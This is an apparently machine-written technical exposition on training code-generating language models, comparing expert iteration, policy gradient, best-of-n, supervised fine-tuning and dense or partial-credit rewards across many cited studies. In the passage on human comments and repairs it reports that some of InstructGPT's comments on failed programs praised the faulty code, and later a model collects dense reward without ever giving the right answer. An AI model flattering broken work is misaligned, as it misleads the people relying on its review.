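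Expert iteration is closely related to policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE. With pass/fail rewards, both take the same first training step on a fresh batch of successes, as long as both average over all samples. REINFORCE then draws new samples, while expert iteration keeps training on the old ones. Reusing samples makes expert iteration simpler to run, but Welleck warns that it can overfit. Expert iteration also discards every failure, whereas GRPO uses failures to lower the probability of wrong programs.

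| Procedure | What it approximates | Cost in training | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with a KL penalty | p\* for the chosen β | Fresh samples throughout, careful tuning | One sample |
| Best-of-n | p\* for a β that depends on n | None, unless the verifier needs training | n samples and a verifier |
| Expert iteration | The base model restricted to correct programs | About 1/p samples per success, repeated fine-tuning | One sample |

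All three depend on the model finding a correct program at some point. Davis and Recht note that no refinement of policy gradient helps if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. An outside source can help, however. Chen and colleagues started from tasks on which their model had found no working program. People commented on its failed attempts, a second model rewrote the programs using the comments, and the first model trained on the rewrites that passed. The target is then no longer the base model restricted to correct programs, because the comments made other programs available.

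### Covering all good answers or settling on a few

Expert iteration and policy gradient both minimise a KL divergence between the model's distribution p and a target, but in opposite directions. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on saved successes, which minimises KL(target‖p), as pretraining does, so the model has to cover every program in the target. Policy gradient with a penalty minimises KL(p‖p\*), where p\* is its target. This divergence is high mainly when the model produces bad programs, and it rises only modestly if the model leaves out some good ones.

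The order affects where training ends only when the model can't match the target exactly. Dymetman gives an example in which the outputs are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols are the same. Of the 27 possible sequences, 9 are correct, and the base model produces a correct sequence 35% of the time. The model in training chooses each symbol using only the previous one, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the last.

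Reward training works around this limitation by concentrating probability on sequences the model can write by repeating the previous symbol. At β = 0.2, the model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it writes 000 97% of the time. The model that minimizes KL in the opposite direction gives probability to all nine correct sequences, but only 39% of its outputs are correct, because covering every good answer can require a misspecified model to produce many bad ones.

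A small β can therefore make a model repeat one correct answer if the model can't represent the distribution that the ideal formula gives. As β shrinks, that distribution approaches the base model's distribution restricted to correct programs, with all their variety.

Policy gradient without a penalty also tends to concentrate probability on the more common right programs when the model has no such limitation. Suppose two right programs have probabilities of 20% and 10%, and all other programs are wrong. If each program has its own score, the first step of policy gradient raises the two scores by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the ratio of their probabilities grows. The reweighting formula would have kept it at two to one. A KL penalty counteracts this drift, which is one reason dropping the penalty is risky.

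In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) use a family of divergences that ranges from one order of KL to the other. The target is always the base model restricted to correct answers. They trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. Divergences close to the order used in reward training gave the highest pass@1, and those close to the order used in imitation gave the highest pass@256.

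Whether it is better for a model to vary its solutions or repeat a single one depends on how people will use it. Variety helps when the user can check every attempt, as with a Lean proof or a function that comes with good tests, because one success in 256 attempts is enough. A user who takes the first program the model writes is better off if the model gives the same correct solution every time.

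## Does feedback beat training on correct examples?

Generating programs, running them and updating the model on the results is a lot of work. The alternative is to collect correct programs and continue next-token prediction on them. In principle, this can make feedback unnecessary. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(data‖p), so if the examples follow the desired distribution q′ and the model fits them perfectly, then p = q′.

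Feedback can therefore beat training on correct examples only when something is wrong with the examples or with how well the model fits them. There may be too few examples, or they may look nothing like the programs the model tends to write. They may also show only finished programs when the user needs a model that can react to a failed test. It is hard to tell from the literature how much these problems matter, because researchers have compared different things. Some train on feedback instead of examples, but most train on examples first and add feedback afterwards. Others use feedback to find or repair programs and then train the model to imitate them.

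### Early experiments with test results

Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that supervised fine-tuning has the wrong objective, because it trains a model to match a reference token by token regardless of whether the program compiles or passes its tests. They also argued that too much fine-tuning leads to memorisation. Their system, PPOCoder, used the PPO algorithm with a reward of 1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. They considered this signal too sparse on its own, so they also rewarded programs for sharing syntax and data flow with a reference solution, which means PPOCoder still learned from the structure of correct examples.

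On APPS, PPOCoder scored only slightly higher than CodeRL, an earlier method that also trained on test results. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists a pass@1 of 1.32% for PPOCoder and 1.30% for CodeRL. Both used CodeT5, an open code model with 770 million parameters.

Liu and colleagues also compared feedback directly with supervised learning. They trained CodeT5 on the 5,000 APPS training problems, which come with about 23 correct programs each, so examples weren't scarce. In the feedback version, they kept the supervised training and added rewards from unit tests, including a penalty for the line that caused an error and partial credit for the share of tests passed. One machine with eight GPUs trained the model for about a day while three more machines of the same size generated programs.

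| Model | Feedback | pass@1 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, 770 million parameters | No | 1.30% | 17.80% |
| CodeT5, 770 million parameters | Yes | 1.45% | 19.92% |
| CodeGen, 2.7 billion parameters | No | 1.64% | 21.44% |
| CodeGen, 2.7 billion parameters | Yes | 2.04% | 23.96% |

Training CodeT5 on feedback produced 15 more correct programs in every 10,000. Using programs generated during training contributed at least as much as using more detailed rewards. Simple rewards on these new programs gave a pass@1 of 1.37%, compared with 1.34% for detailed rewards on programs generated in advance.

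Liu and colleagues also counted the errors in CodeGen's programs before and after training on feedback. Fewer programs crashed or failed to compile, and syntax errors fell the most. In his January 2024 lecture, Welleck concluded that improvements from reinforcement learning so far "may be explained by syntax/index fixes". An index error means reading past the end of a list. This would explain why the pass rates hardly moved, since a program that now compiles can still give the wrong answer. But CodeGen had still made these mistakes after training on many thousands of correct programs, so the feedback taught it something the examples had not.

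*Beyond Human Data* (2023) used expert iteration, which trains a model only on those of its own programs that pass the tests. Google's PaLM 2 models wrote 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory APPS problems, about 150,000 per round. Welleck reports that the models improved at first and then overfitted, though training raised pass@k. On a mathematics benchmark with 7,500 training problems, the same method kept improving results over several rounds. The models may have overfitted on code because there were fewer problems, and each round added new solutions but no new tasks.

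### Comments, repairs and the benchmark's own solutions

In 2023, Chen and colleagues used people's written comments to get training examples for tasks their model had failed to solve. They started from CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, and sampled 30 programs for each of the 974 MBPP tasks. On 321 tasks, none of the 30 programs passed.

For each of these tasks, a paid annotator picked a failed program that looked easy to fix. The annotator described what was wrong with it and how to fix it, then repaired it with as few edits as possible. After quality checks, 195 examples remained, each containing a failed program, the written feedback and the repaired program. Each example took 27 minutes on average and cost $23, so the collection cost about $4,500.

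The comments helped CodeGen-Mono little at first. With one worked example in the prompt, 2.0% of its repairs passed, compared with 0.4% when the researchers swapped in comments from other tasks. So they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on 44 of the sets to turn a failed program and a comment into a repair. This copy wrote 30 repairs for each of 128 other tasks. Of these repairs, 19% passed, and 78 tasks had at least one that passed. The researchers took one passing repair for each of the 78 tasks and fine-tuned the original model to produce it from the task description alone. The table gives the results on 100 further tasks.

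| Fine-tuning data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Comments and repairs by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model (better of two versions) | 25% | 59% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| Repairs by the trained copy, from people's comments | 36% | 68% |

Every method in this table uses supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment compares sources of examples. Training on the copy's repairs raised pass@1 by 10 points, while training on the benchmark's own solutions lowered it by 4, even though those solutions were correct and covered the same tasks.

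Chen and colleagues suspected that the benchmark's solutions were too unlike what the model would write. They measured each program's perplexity under the original model and found that very high perplexity was more common among the benchmark's solutions than among either set of repairs. A repair keeps most of the model's own program and changes the part that was wrong, so the model has less to relearn. The human repairs had the same advantage and worked nearly as well, which suggests that starting from the model's own failures mattered more than who repaired them.

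The results with InstructGPT fit this explanation less well. InstructGPT also repaired the model's failed programs, but training on its repairs brought no gain. It may have rewritten the programs more freely, but the perplexity comparison didn't cover this. The researchers inspected 50 of its comments and found that some were irrelevant and others praised the faulty code.

The study used only 100 test tasks, so the trained copy's 3-point lead over human repairs could easily be chance. Its 14-point lead over the benchmark's solutions is less likely to be. Supervised fine-tuning also had few examples to train on. Ordinary correct examples can help when there are enough of them, as they did for Codex-S.

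### Feedback for larger code models

Finished solutions never show a programmer reading a failed test and fixing the code. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3.1 models to do this by giving them up to three attempts at each contest problem. After a failed attempt, the model saw the results of a few public tests, and a larger set of private tests determined the reward at the end. The models had already had supervised fine-tuning on instructions and code. Training used about 12,700 problems from CodeContests, with 12,000 updates to the 8-billion-parameter model and 8,000 to the 70-billion-parameter model.

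| Model | Feedback training | Three independent attempts | Up to three attempts with test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Before | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | After | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70 billion parameters | Before | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| 70 billion parameters | After | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before this training, test results barely helped the models, which often repeated their previous program. Afterwards, the larger model gained almost 10 points from seeing them. To check that it was using the information, Gehring and colleagues showed it test results from an unrelated problem, and it repaired far fewer programs. The smaller model also learned to use test results, but it became worse at independent attempts.

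In its plain-language summary for ICML 2025, *RLEF* recommends training models with reinforcement learning in the domains where people will use them. The scores above support training in those domains. But the scores compare each model with its own starting point, so they don't show how well a model would do after imitating successful repairs.

Jiang and colleagues, who rewarded a model for predicting the values of variables, compare imitation with training on feedback. All the models below started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and the scores are averages over three coding benchmarks.

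| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8 |
| OlympicCoder: imitating DeepSeek-R1 on contest problems | 50.6 |
| OCR-Qwen: imitating DeepSeek-R1 on up to 730,000 examples | 57.7 |
| Pass/fail feedback with PPO | 54.3 |
| Pass/fail feedback with REINFORCE++ | 56.2 |
| Pass/fail feedback with GRPO | 60.9 |
| GRPO with variable values | 63.7 |

Jiang and colleagues see an advantage for reinforcement learning here, though the comparison isn't controlled. The two models trained by imitation failed to beat the starting model even with a much stronger teacher, but other teams had trained them on different data. In the same table, two of the three reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE++, made the model worse when they had only pass/fail feedback. Better settings might have helped them, but Jiang and colleagues didn't tune the settings because each run took about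 three days on eight GPUs.

Results with other starting models were no more reliable. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, GRPO raised the score on LeetCode problems from 12.8 to 21.1 but lowered it on HumanEval from 68.9 to 59.8. The average didn't change for this model or for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding the variable values raised both models' averages by about 10 points. So whether feedback beats imitation can depend on what the feedback contains and on the algorithm, even when the tasks and tests stay the same.

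Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, also made the feedback more specific, by testing each function separately. A larger model split reference solutions into functions and wrote tests for each, and the model in training then filled in the functions. The test results locate faults well. Replacing the functions that failed with reference versions repaired 75% of the faulty programs, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 33%.

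But the training gains were small. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct solved 15 of the 148 tasks in BigCodeBench Hard (10.1%) before this training, 17 (11.5%) after training with verdicts on whole programs, and 19 (12.8%) after training with verdicts on functions. The lead of function verdicts persisted in three training runs. Each run took little compute, with one pass over about 11,400 programs on two GPUs, though preparing the data took another 78 GPU-hours. About 5,000 of those programs were reference solutions, so the model learned from correct examples and feedback together, and the researchers compared this method only with other ways of training on preferences or verdicts.

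Nechnech and colleagues left out the reference solutions when training DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct. They report that adding *off-policy* samples (programs the model had not written itself) made its results worse. In the test they describe in detail, they replaced DeepSeek-Coder's own attempts with those of the smaller Qwen model. With whole-program verdicts, DeepSeek-Coder's score on LiveCodeBench (a set of contest problems) fell from 12.7% to 11.2%. It solved one task fewer on BigCodeBench Hard, but improved from 79.3% to 80.5% on HumanEval. These results point in the same direction as the perplexity result from the repair experiment, but the differences are too small and mixed to add much evidence.

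### When demonstrations were enough

*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) makes the clearest case for correct examples. It introduces a benchmark of 1,877 synthetic problems in which a model must work out why a GPU training job failed. The model reads the settings and logs, then returns the fault, some calculated quantities and corrected settings. A program grades each part, so an answer can earn partial credit. As with code, answers can be checked reliably and with little effort, though the task isn't writing code.

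They had planned to compare the two methods directly. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one pass over 1,200 demonstrations raised the score on hard problems from 31.1 to 78.5, while 15 steps of GRPO left it at 31.4. So before the main experiment, they put in writing that they would instead test what feedback adds after demonstrations. In that experiment, supervised fine-tuning made two passes over the demonstrations and GRPO ran for 60 steps.

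| Training | Hard problems | Shifted problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| Feedback only | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| Demonstrations only | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Demonstrations, then feedback | 83.0 | 85.8 |

The shifted problems used wordings and variants of the faults that were not in the model's training data. Sagtani and Garg chose in advance which kinds of problem to test. On those, feedback added 0.22 points in the hard set (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points in the shifted set (0.02 to 0.68). The gain in the shifted set is detectable, but far too small to matter to most users.

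On the shifted problems, the complete pipeline scored 51.8 points higher than the untrained model, and training on demonstrations alone accounted for 51.5 of those points. If the pipeline had been compared only with the untrained model, readers might have credited much of the gain to reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to distrust any study that reports only the total gain from supervised fine-tuning and feedback together.

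These problems suit imitation unusually well because the program that generates each problem also supplies the answer, so the demonstrations contain no errors. On the training problems, q already equals q′, and the only thing feedback can improve is the fit. Someone who wants a model to write a web application doesn't have a similar source of error-free answers.

The feedback stage was also very short. GRPO ran for 60 steps of 16 problems each, or 960 problems, so it didn't get through the 1,200 training problems even once. Jiang and colleagues used the same learning rate for up to 1,000 steps. The whole study cost $8.69 in computing. Sagtani and Garg therefore limit their claim to this scale and name longer training as the most obvious thing that could change the result.

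Sagtani and Garg also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on length. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still lost points on 160 hard problems. On 95 of these, its three test answers all received the same score, as if it were repeating the same mistake. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores, so it would learn little from such mistakes. They call this a hypothesis, and measuring it on three answers probably overstates the effect. In training, each group had eight answers and the sampling was more random, so identical scores must have been less common.

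### A model as judge or as teacher

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Soft-SVeRL* on a different task, following precise instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points without using a certain word. They started from Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model that had been through further supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and code, and used about 56,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, and a second model judged whether an answer met each item. They then trained the model with GRPO for 500 steps, using the share of items met as the reward.

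For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on answers written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The table includes two math benchmarks, although the training prompts contained no math. IFEval is a test of instruction following that a program can grade.

| Training | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| Imitating GPT-OSS-120B | 81.9 | 83.6 | 31.8 |
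| Feedback from GPT-OSS-20B, with checklists | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |
| Feedback from GPT-OSS-120B, with checklists | 85.0 | 90.2 | 40.0 |
| Feedback from GPT-OSS-120B, one verdict per answer | 85.6 | 88.0 | 39.2 |

The small judge's advantage over the large teacher seems to depend heavily on DeepSeek-R1's checklists. When GPT-OSS-20B gave a single verdict on each answer without them, the trained model scored 80.8 on IFEval, slightly below the model trained by imitation. The quality of the checklists also mattered. After 200 steps, the model scored 82.4 with DeepSeek-R1's checklists but only 75.1 with checklists that Command R7B had written itself.

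The last row of the table is a fairer comparison. There, GPT-OSS-120B judges the smaller model's answers without a checklist, and training on those judgments beats training on GPT-OSS-120B's own answers by 3.7 points. This fits the earlier idea that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. However, Dash and colleagues don't mention removing GPT-OSS-120B's failed answers before the smaller model imitated them. A simple check of those answers against the instructions might have narrowed the gap.

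Imitation lowered mathematics scores by about 4 points, while feedback raised them slightly. Dash and colleagues attribute the drop to imitation forcing the model to match the teacher's whole way of writing, including parts unrelated to the instructions. Reinforcement learning reweights answers that the model already gives, so it is less likely to disturb other abilities. They trained without a KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why the mathematics scores held up. Feedback doesn't always preserve other abilities, though. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, GRPO lowered Llama's HumanEval score by 9 points.

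### Why the results differ

Whether feedback beats training on correct examples depends largely on where the examples come from. Sagtani and Garg had one perfect answer for every training problem, and any other answer was wrong. A programming task, by contrast, has many correct solutions, and a collected example shows only one of them, written in someone else's style. Fine-tuning then partly trains the model to copy that style. This matters most when there are few examples, as with the 78 solutions from MBPP. With tens of thousands of problems, as with Codex-S, a model can learn what correct solutions have in common. Having several solutions to each problem should help too, although APPS had about 23 per problem and feedback still improved results a little.

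How much GRPO can learn after fine-tuning also depends on how the remaining mistakes are spread across tasks. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time, but one has an 80% chance of success on every task, while the other always solves four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth. If each writes eight programs per task, the first produces both passes and failures on 83% of tasks, which gives GRPO plenty to learn from. The second never produces both on the same task, so GRPO learns nothing, however long it runs.

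A single correct example for each failed task could help the second model, which lacks exactly that information. The repair experiment took this approach, using people's comments to supply what 30 samples per task had not. Examples are therefore better for fixing consistent mistakes, and feedback is better for fixing occasional ones. Sagtani and Garg predict that feedback would add more on tasks where fine-tuning leaves random errors, but nobody has yet tested this by varying only the type of error.

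The effect of training length is harder to isolate. Training ranged from 60 steps to 12,000 updates across the studies, and the study with the shortest feedback training found the smallest effect. But it also had the best demonstrations, so we can't tell whether the short training or the good demonstrations made the effect small. Running the same experiment for 1,000 steps would take little compute and answer much of the question.

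Finally, the comparison can change when people use the model on tasks it wasn't trained on. Sagtani and Garg's shifted problems still came from the same generator, and feedback added a third of a point on them. In Dash and colleagues' experiment, the difference between feedback and imitation was 2.3 points on the training task and 6 to 7.5 points in mathematics. Gehring and colleagues trained their large model only on contest problems, but it also improved from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. Feedback's advantage may therefore be largest on tasks outside the training set, which a comparison on the training task alone would miss.

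## How often must the model already succeed before feedback helps?

A verifier can only reward programs that the model writes, so training on feedback depends on how often the model already succeeds. Suppose it makes eight attempts at each problem:

| Success rate | Chance that at least one of eight attempts passes |
|---|---|
| 30% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which the attempts all fail or all pass. At a success rate of 99%, all the attempts pass in 92% of groups.

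These are the odds for a single visit to a single problem, and a training run makes many visits. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave their models 64 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each, for 768 steps, or 786,432 attempts in total. If the success rate were 0.1% on every problem, about 790 attempts would pass. Even at one in a million, there would be a 54% chance of at least one pass. So there is no fixed success rate below which learning is impossible, but successes have to come often enough to change the model before the developers run out of computing time.

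The spread of successes across problems also matters, as it did with the two models that were both right 80% of the time. If a model succeeds 3% of the time on every problem, 22% of its groups of eight contain a success. If it succeeds 30% of the time on a tenth of the problems and never on the rest, only 9% of its groups contain one.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure that tells these two cases apart. For any number N, the *coverage profile* is

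Cov(N) = the chance that q′(y | x) / p(y | x) ≥ N,

where x is a random prompt and y is an answer drawn from the desired distribution q′. In words, it is the share of wanted answers that the model produces at least N times too rarely. Despite the name, a lower value is better. If each problem has one right program, Cov(100) is 0% for the model that succeeds 3% of the time everywhere and 90% for the other one.

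The coverage profile largely determines how well best-of-n sampling works. If the model is at most M times less likely than q′ to produce an answer, a few times M samples will usually include something as good. More exactly, if Cov(M) is at most one half and we draw 2M · ln(1/ε) samples, the success rate is at most Cov(M) + ε below that of q′. For M = 100 and ε = 1%, this takes 921 samples.

For any model, Chen and colleagues also construct a verifier with which best-of-n's success rate is lower than that of a single draw from q′ by at least half of Cov(2n). The verifier accepts only answers that the model produces at most 1/(2n) times as often as q′ does. Drawing n samples multiplies the model's chance of finding such an answer by at most n, so best-of-n finds one at most half as often as a single draw from q′ does.

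That verifier is a worst case, built to expose the model's gaps. A real test suite accepts many different programs, and a model may pass with programs that are rare under q′. Because the coverage profile compares whole texts, it can make a model look worse than it is on tasks where only the final answer counts.

### When a lower loss makes a worse starting point

KL(q′‖p) is the average of log(q′/p), while the coverage profile measures how often this log ratio is large. The two can rank models differently. Suppose the training data is perfect, with one right program for each prompt. Model A gives the right program a probability of one eighth on every prompt. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on 90% of prompts and one in a million on the rest.

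| Model | Average loss (bits) | Success with one sample | Success with the best of 100 | Cov(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 12.5% | over 99.99% | 0% |
| B | 2.0 | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Model B has the lower loss and is much more useful before training on feedback. But feedback can improve model A far more, because model A already produces each correct program occasionally.

Chen and colleagues observed such a reversal during training. They trained small models to find paths through networks. Several paths were valid, but the training data always used one chosen by a fixed rule in 90% of the networks and by the opposite rule in the rest. The models couldn't predict which rule applied. The loss kept falling throughout training, but coverage was best partway through and then got worse.

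A simplified version shows why. A model that follows each rule half the time has a loss of 1 bit, and with eight samples it finds the right path 99.6% of the time. If it instead follows the common rule 90% of the time, its loss falls to 0.47 bits, but its success rate with eight samples also falls, to 95.7%. Developers who pick the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore start feedback training from the wrong one. In the experiment, a procedure that compares checkpoints in pairs made better choices. It picks the one that the others least often beat by a factor of N on held-out examples.

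The *coverage principle* is more encouraging. It states that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage even when the loss is very high. In the earlier example, the model's data contained no program that handled an unusual file encoding. If the model gives such programs zero probability, KL(q‖p) is infinite. But they make up only one in a thousand of the programs that read text files, so the coverage profile measured against q is at most 0.1%. Length has a similar effect. In another path-finding experiment, the KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the path, while the coverage profile didn't grow.

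The proof assumes that some candidate model matches the data distribution exactly, and that prompts are distributed the same way in pretraining and afterwards. More importantly, it covers only answers that the data contains, so good coverage of the web is of little use for a task that the web hardly contains. If right programs make up 30% of the data and the model misses 2% of the data at some level N, it misses at most 2% / 0.3 = 6.7% of the right programs at a level about three times as high. If right programs make up only 1% of the data, the same calculation gives a bound of 200%, which guarantees nothing.

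The results also concern best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, whereas in training one success makes the next more likely. Chen and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are still unclear, so we need experiments to find them.

### Starting from different success rates

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a famous film line about a box of chocolates, a task chosen because they could easily measure how often a model succeeded before training. The sparse reward was zero unless the output contained the exact line, and extra text lowered it somewhat. They used this reward to train four unmodified models and a version of each that had first undergone supervised fine-tuning on film quotes, a fifth of which were the target line. The table gives the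 share of 10,000 samples that contained the line.

| Model | Unmodified, before feedback | Unmodified, after feedback | Fine-tuned, before feedback | Fine-tuned, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The researchers trained a third version of each model not to write the line, which lowered the line's rate to 0.00%. The rate stayed at zero in all four models.

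The unmodified models differ in size and training as well as starting rate, so comparing versions of a single model is cleaner. Feedback raised one version of Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to 10.0% and another from 14.04% to 98.7%. Size did not make up for a lack of coverage, since the largest model never produced the line unless its fine-tuning data included it.

I doubt that there is a "strict threshold", as Clay and colleagues call it, between the models that started with success rates of about 3.5% and 0.5%. Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose twentyfold, which looks more like slow learning than no learning. Qwen2-7B's reward also stayed flat for about 40 steps before it climbed. In the two-output model we used for policy gradient, reaching 50% takes about six times as long from 0.48% as from 3.52%, so longer training might have been enough for Qwen3-1.7B.

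Even if the measured rate is 0.00% because none of 10,000 samples contains the line, the true rate could be as high as about 0.03%.

### A reward for every step

The second task was a single problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The goal is to count the pairs of integers x and y from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

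Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this problem with two kinds of reward. The sparse reward was 1 for the answer 117 and 0 otherwise. For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution for five milestones, such as setting up the factorisation and subtracting the double-counted pair. Later milestones added more to the reward, and all five together added 0.6. The answer 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, also received 0.6. Solutions lost points for repeating steps without making progress and for failing to mark a final answer.

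| Training on feedback | Unmodified model | Fine-tuned on the right answer first | Right answer trained away first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 10.2% | 85.9% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 92.2% | 86.7% | 0% |

With the sparse reward, the unmodified model went from 5 correct answers in 128 samples to 13, a difference that could be partly luck. Qwen2-7B started from nearly the same rate and learned the film line almost perfectly. So a starting rate of about 4% can be enough in one case but too low in another.

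The dense reward helped enormously, but it also supplied a lot of information, because whoever wrote the milestones had already solved the problem and knew the most tempting wrong answer. A test suite lacks that information, so it could confirm that 117 is right but couldn't reward a model for factorising the equation. The researchers also trained and tested on the same single problem, so the 92.2% doesn't show whether the model got better at others.

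In Clay and colleagues' results on the film line, a dense reward for similar spelling raised Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% for the sparse reward. The dense reward also raised Qwen2-1.5B to 7.0%, but every model that started at 0.00% stayed there. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the base model.

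In one of these failures, the model that had unlearned the answer 117 reached an average reward of about 0.6 with the dense reward, without ever giving that answer. It would earn the same by answering 118 every time, so it may have learned everything except the last step.

### Partial credit from tests

For code, the obvious dense reward is the share of tests that a program passes. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried it on a task that their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, couldn't do. None of its 128 attempts per problem passed all the tests. The task was to write programs in a small language that the researchers based on Manufactoria, a puzzle game from 2010. These programs sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, for example by accepting only robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours.

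At first, training with GRPO on pass/fail rewards did not improve the model. Partial credit did, but after about 100 steps the reward stopped rising, and fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. The researchers then switched back to pass/fail rewards. The pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The number of attempts helps explain how such a low rate could be enough. Each step included 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, so even a pass rate of 0.01% would produce a success about every 13 steps. Partial credit only had to take the model from practically never succeeding to succeeding very rarely. On a harder family of puzzles, the pass rate stayed at zero even with partial credit.

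On ordinary programming problems, partial credit has been much less useful. Li and colleagues trained three models on 3,521 problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, with either pass/fail rewards or partial credit for the share of tests passed. They trained one of the models with two algorithms, which made four comparisons. Partial credit changed average pass@1 by between −2.2 and +0.3 points, and it lowered pass@16 by about 2 points in all four. Starting with partial credit and switching to pass/fail after 256 steps, much as Sun and colleagues had done, made no real difference.

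Li and colleagues traced the problem to what the tests reward. They took 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed and used DeepSeek-R1 to sort the failed programs into those that needed a small fix and those with the wrong approach. On 57% of the problems, partial credit would have made the model more likely to write a program with the wrong approach and less likely to write a fixable one. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time and scored higher than a program with a better method but a logical error.

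The models' starting points help reconcile the two studies. Sun and colleagues' model had no successes, so any signal was an improvement. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the model trained on pass/fail rewards solved 2,702 of the 3,521 training problems at least once. The model trained on partial credit solved 45 problems that the pass/fail model didn't, and missed 52 that it did.

Developers can change how much reward a program gets for partial success. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the fraction of tests passed before the first failure, so a program that passes the first half and then fails gets 0.25. This favours programs that pass most of the tests before failing, but one that passes the first 84% still gets 0.71, even if its method cannot be fixed.

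Partial credit does have an advantage when some tests are wrong. In the competition problems used for *X-Coder* (2026), about 5.3% of the expected test results were wrong. If such errors were independent, a correct program would fail at least one of 20 tests about two thirds of the time, and would then get no reward under pass/fail scoring. Partial credit would reduce its reward by only about 5% on average.

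### Easier problems

Some dense rewards are calculated from the model's own attempts. To judge one step of a solution, the developers have the model continue from that point several times and check whether the step made success more likely. This method doesn't require milestones, but if every continuation fails, every step gets a reward of zero.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small Qwen model to find which branch of a network leads to a given end point. When the network had ten branches of ten points each, the model never succeeded at first, and all four training methods failed: ordinary training on feedback, two methods that reward single steps, and one that encourages variety. On a smaller network with three short branches, the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, and all four methods worked.

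Changing the training problems fixed this. When half of them were networks with five branches of five points, a model trained with ordinary pass/fail feedback solved the large networks too. A model trained only on the five-branch networks solved about 65% of the large ones.

Practising only on much easier problems didn't help. After practising on networks with two branches, the model often explored only two branches of the large ones before answering. After practising on branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. But when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all the sizes together, the model learned to solve the large networks, so developers may not have to guess the right difficulty in advance.

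In the Manufactoria experiments, the kind of practice problem also mattered. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. After practising on puzzles about matching patterns, the model mastered the target task, finding a sequence of colours, without partial credit. Practice on puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers did not prepare it for that task.

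### More attempts and a few demonstrations

More attempts per problem make rare successes easier to find. At a success rate of 0.1%, going from 8 attempts to 512 raises the chance of at least one success from 0.8% to 40%. But returning to the problem 64 times, with 8 attempts each time, would give the same chance, so it isn't obvious that all 512 attempts should be made at once.

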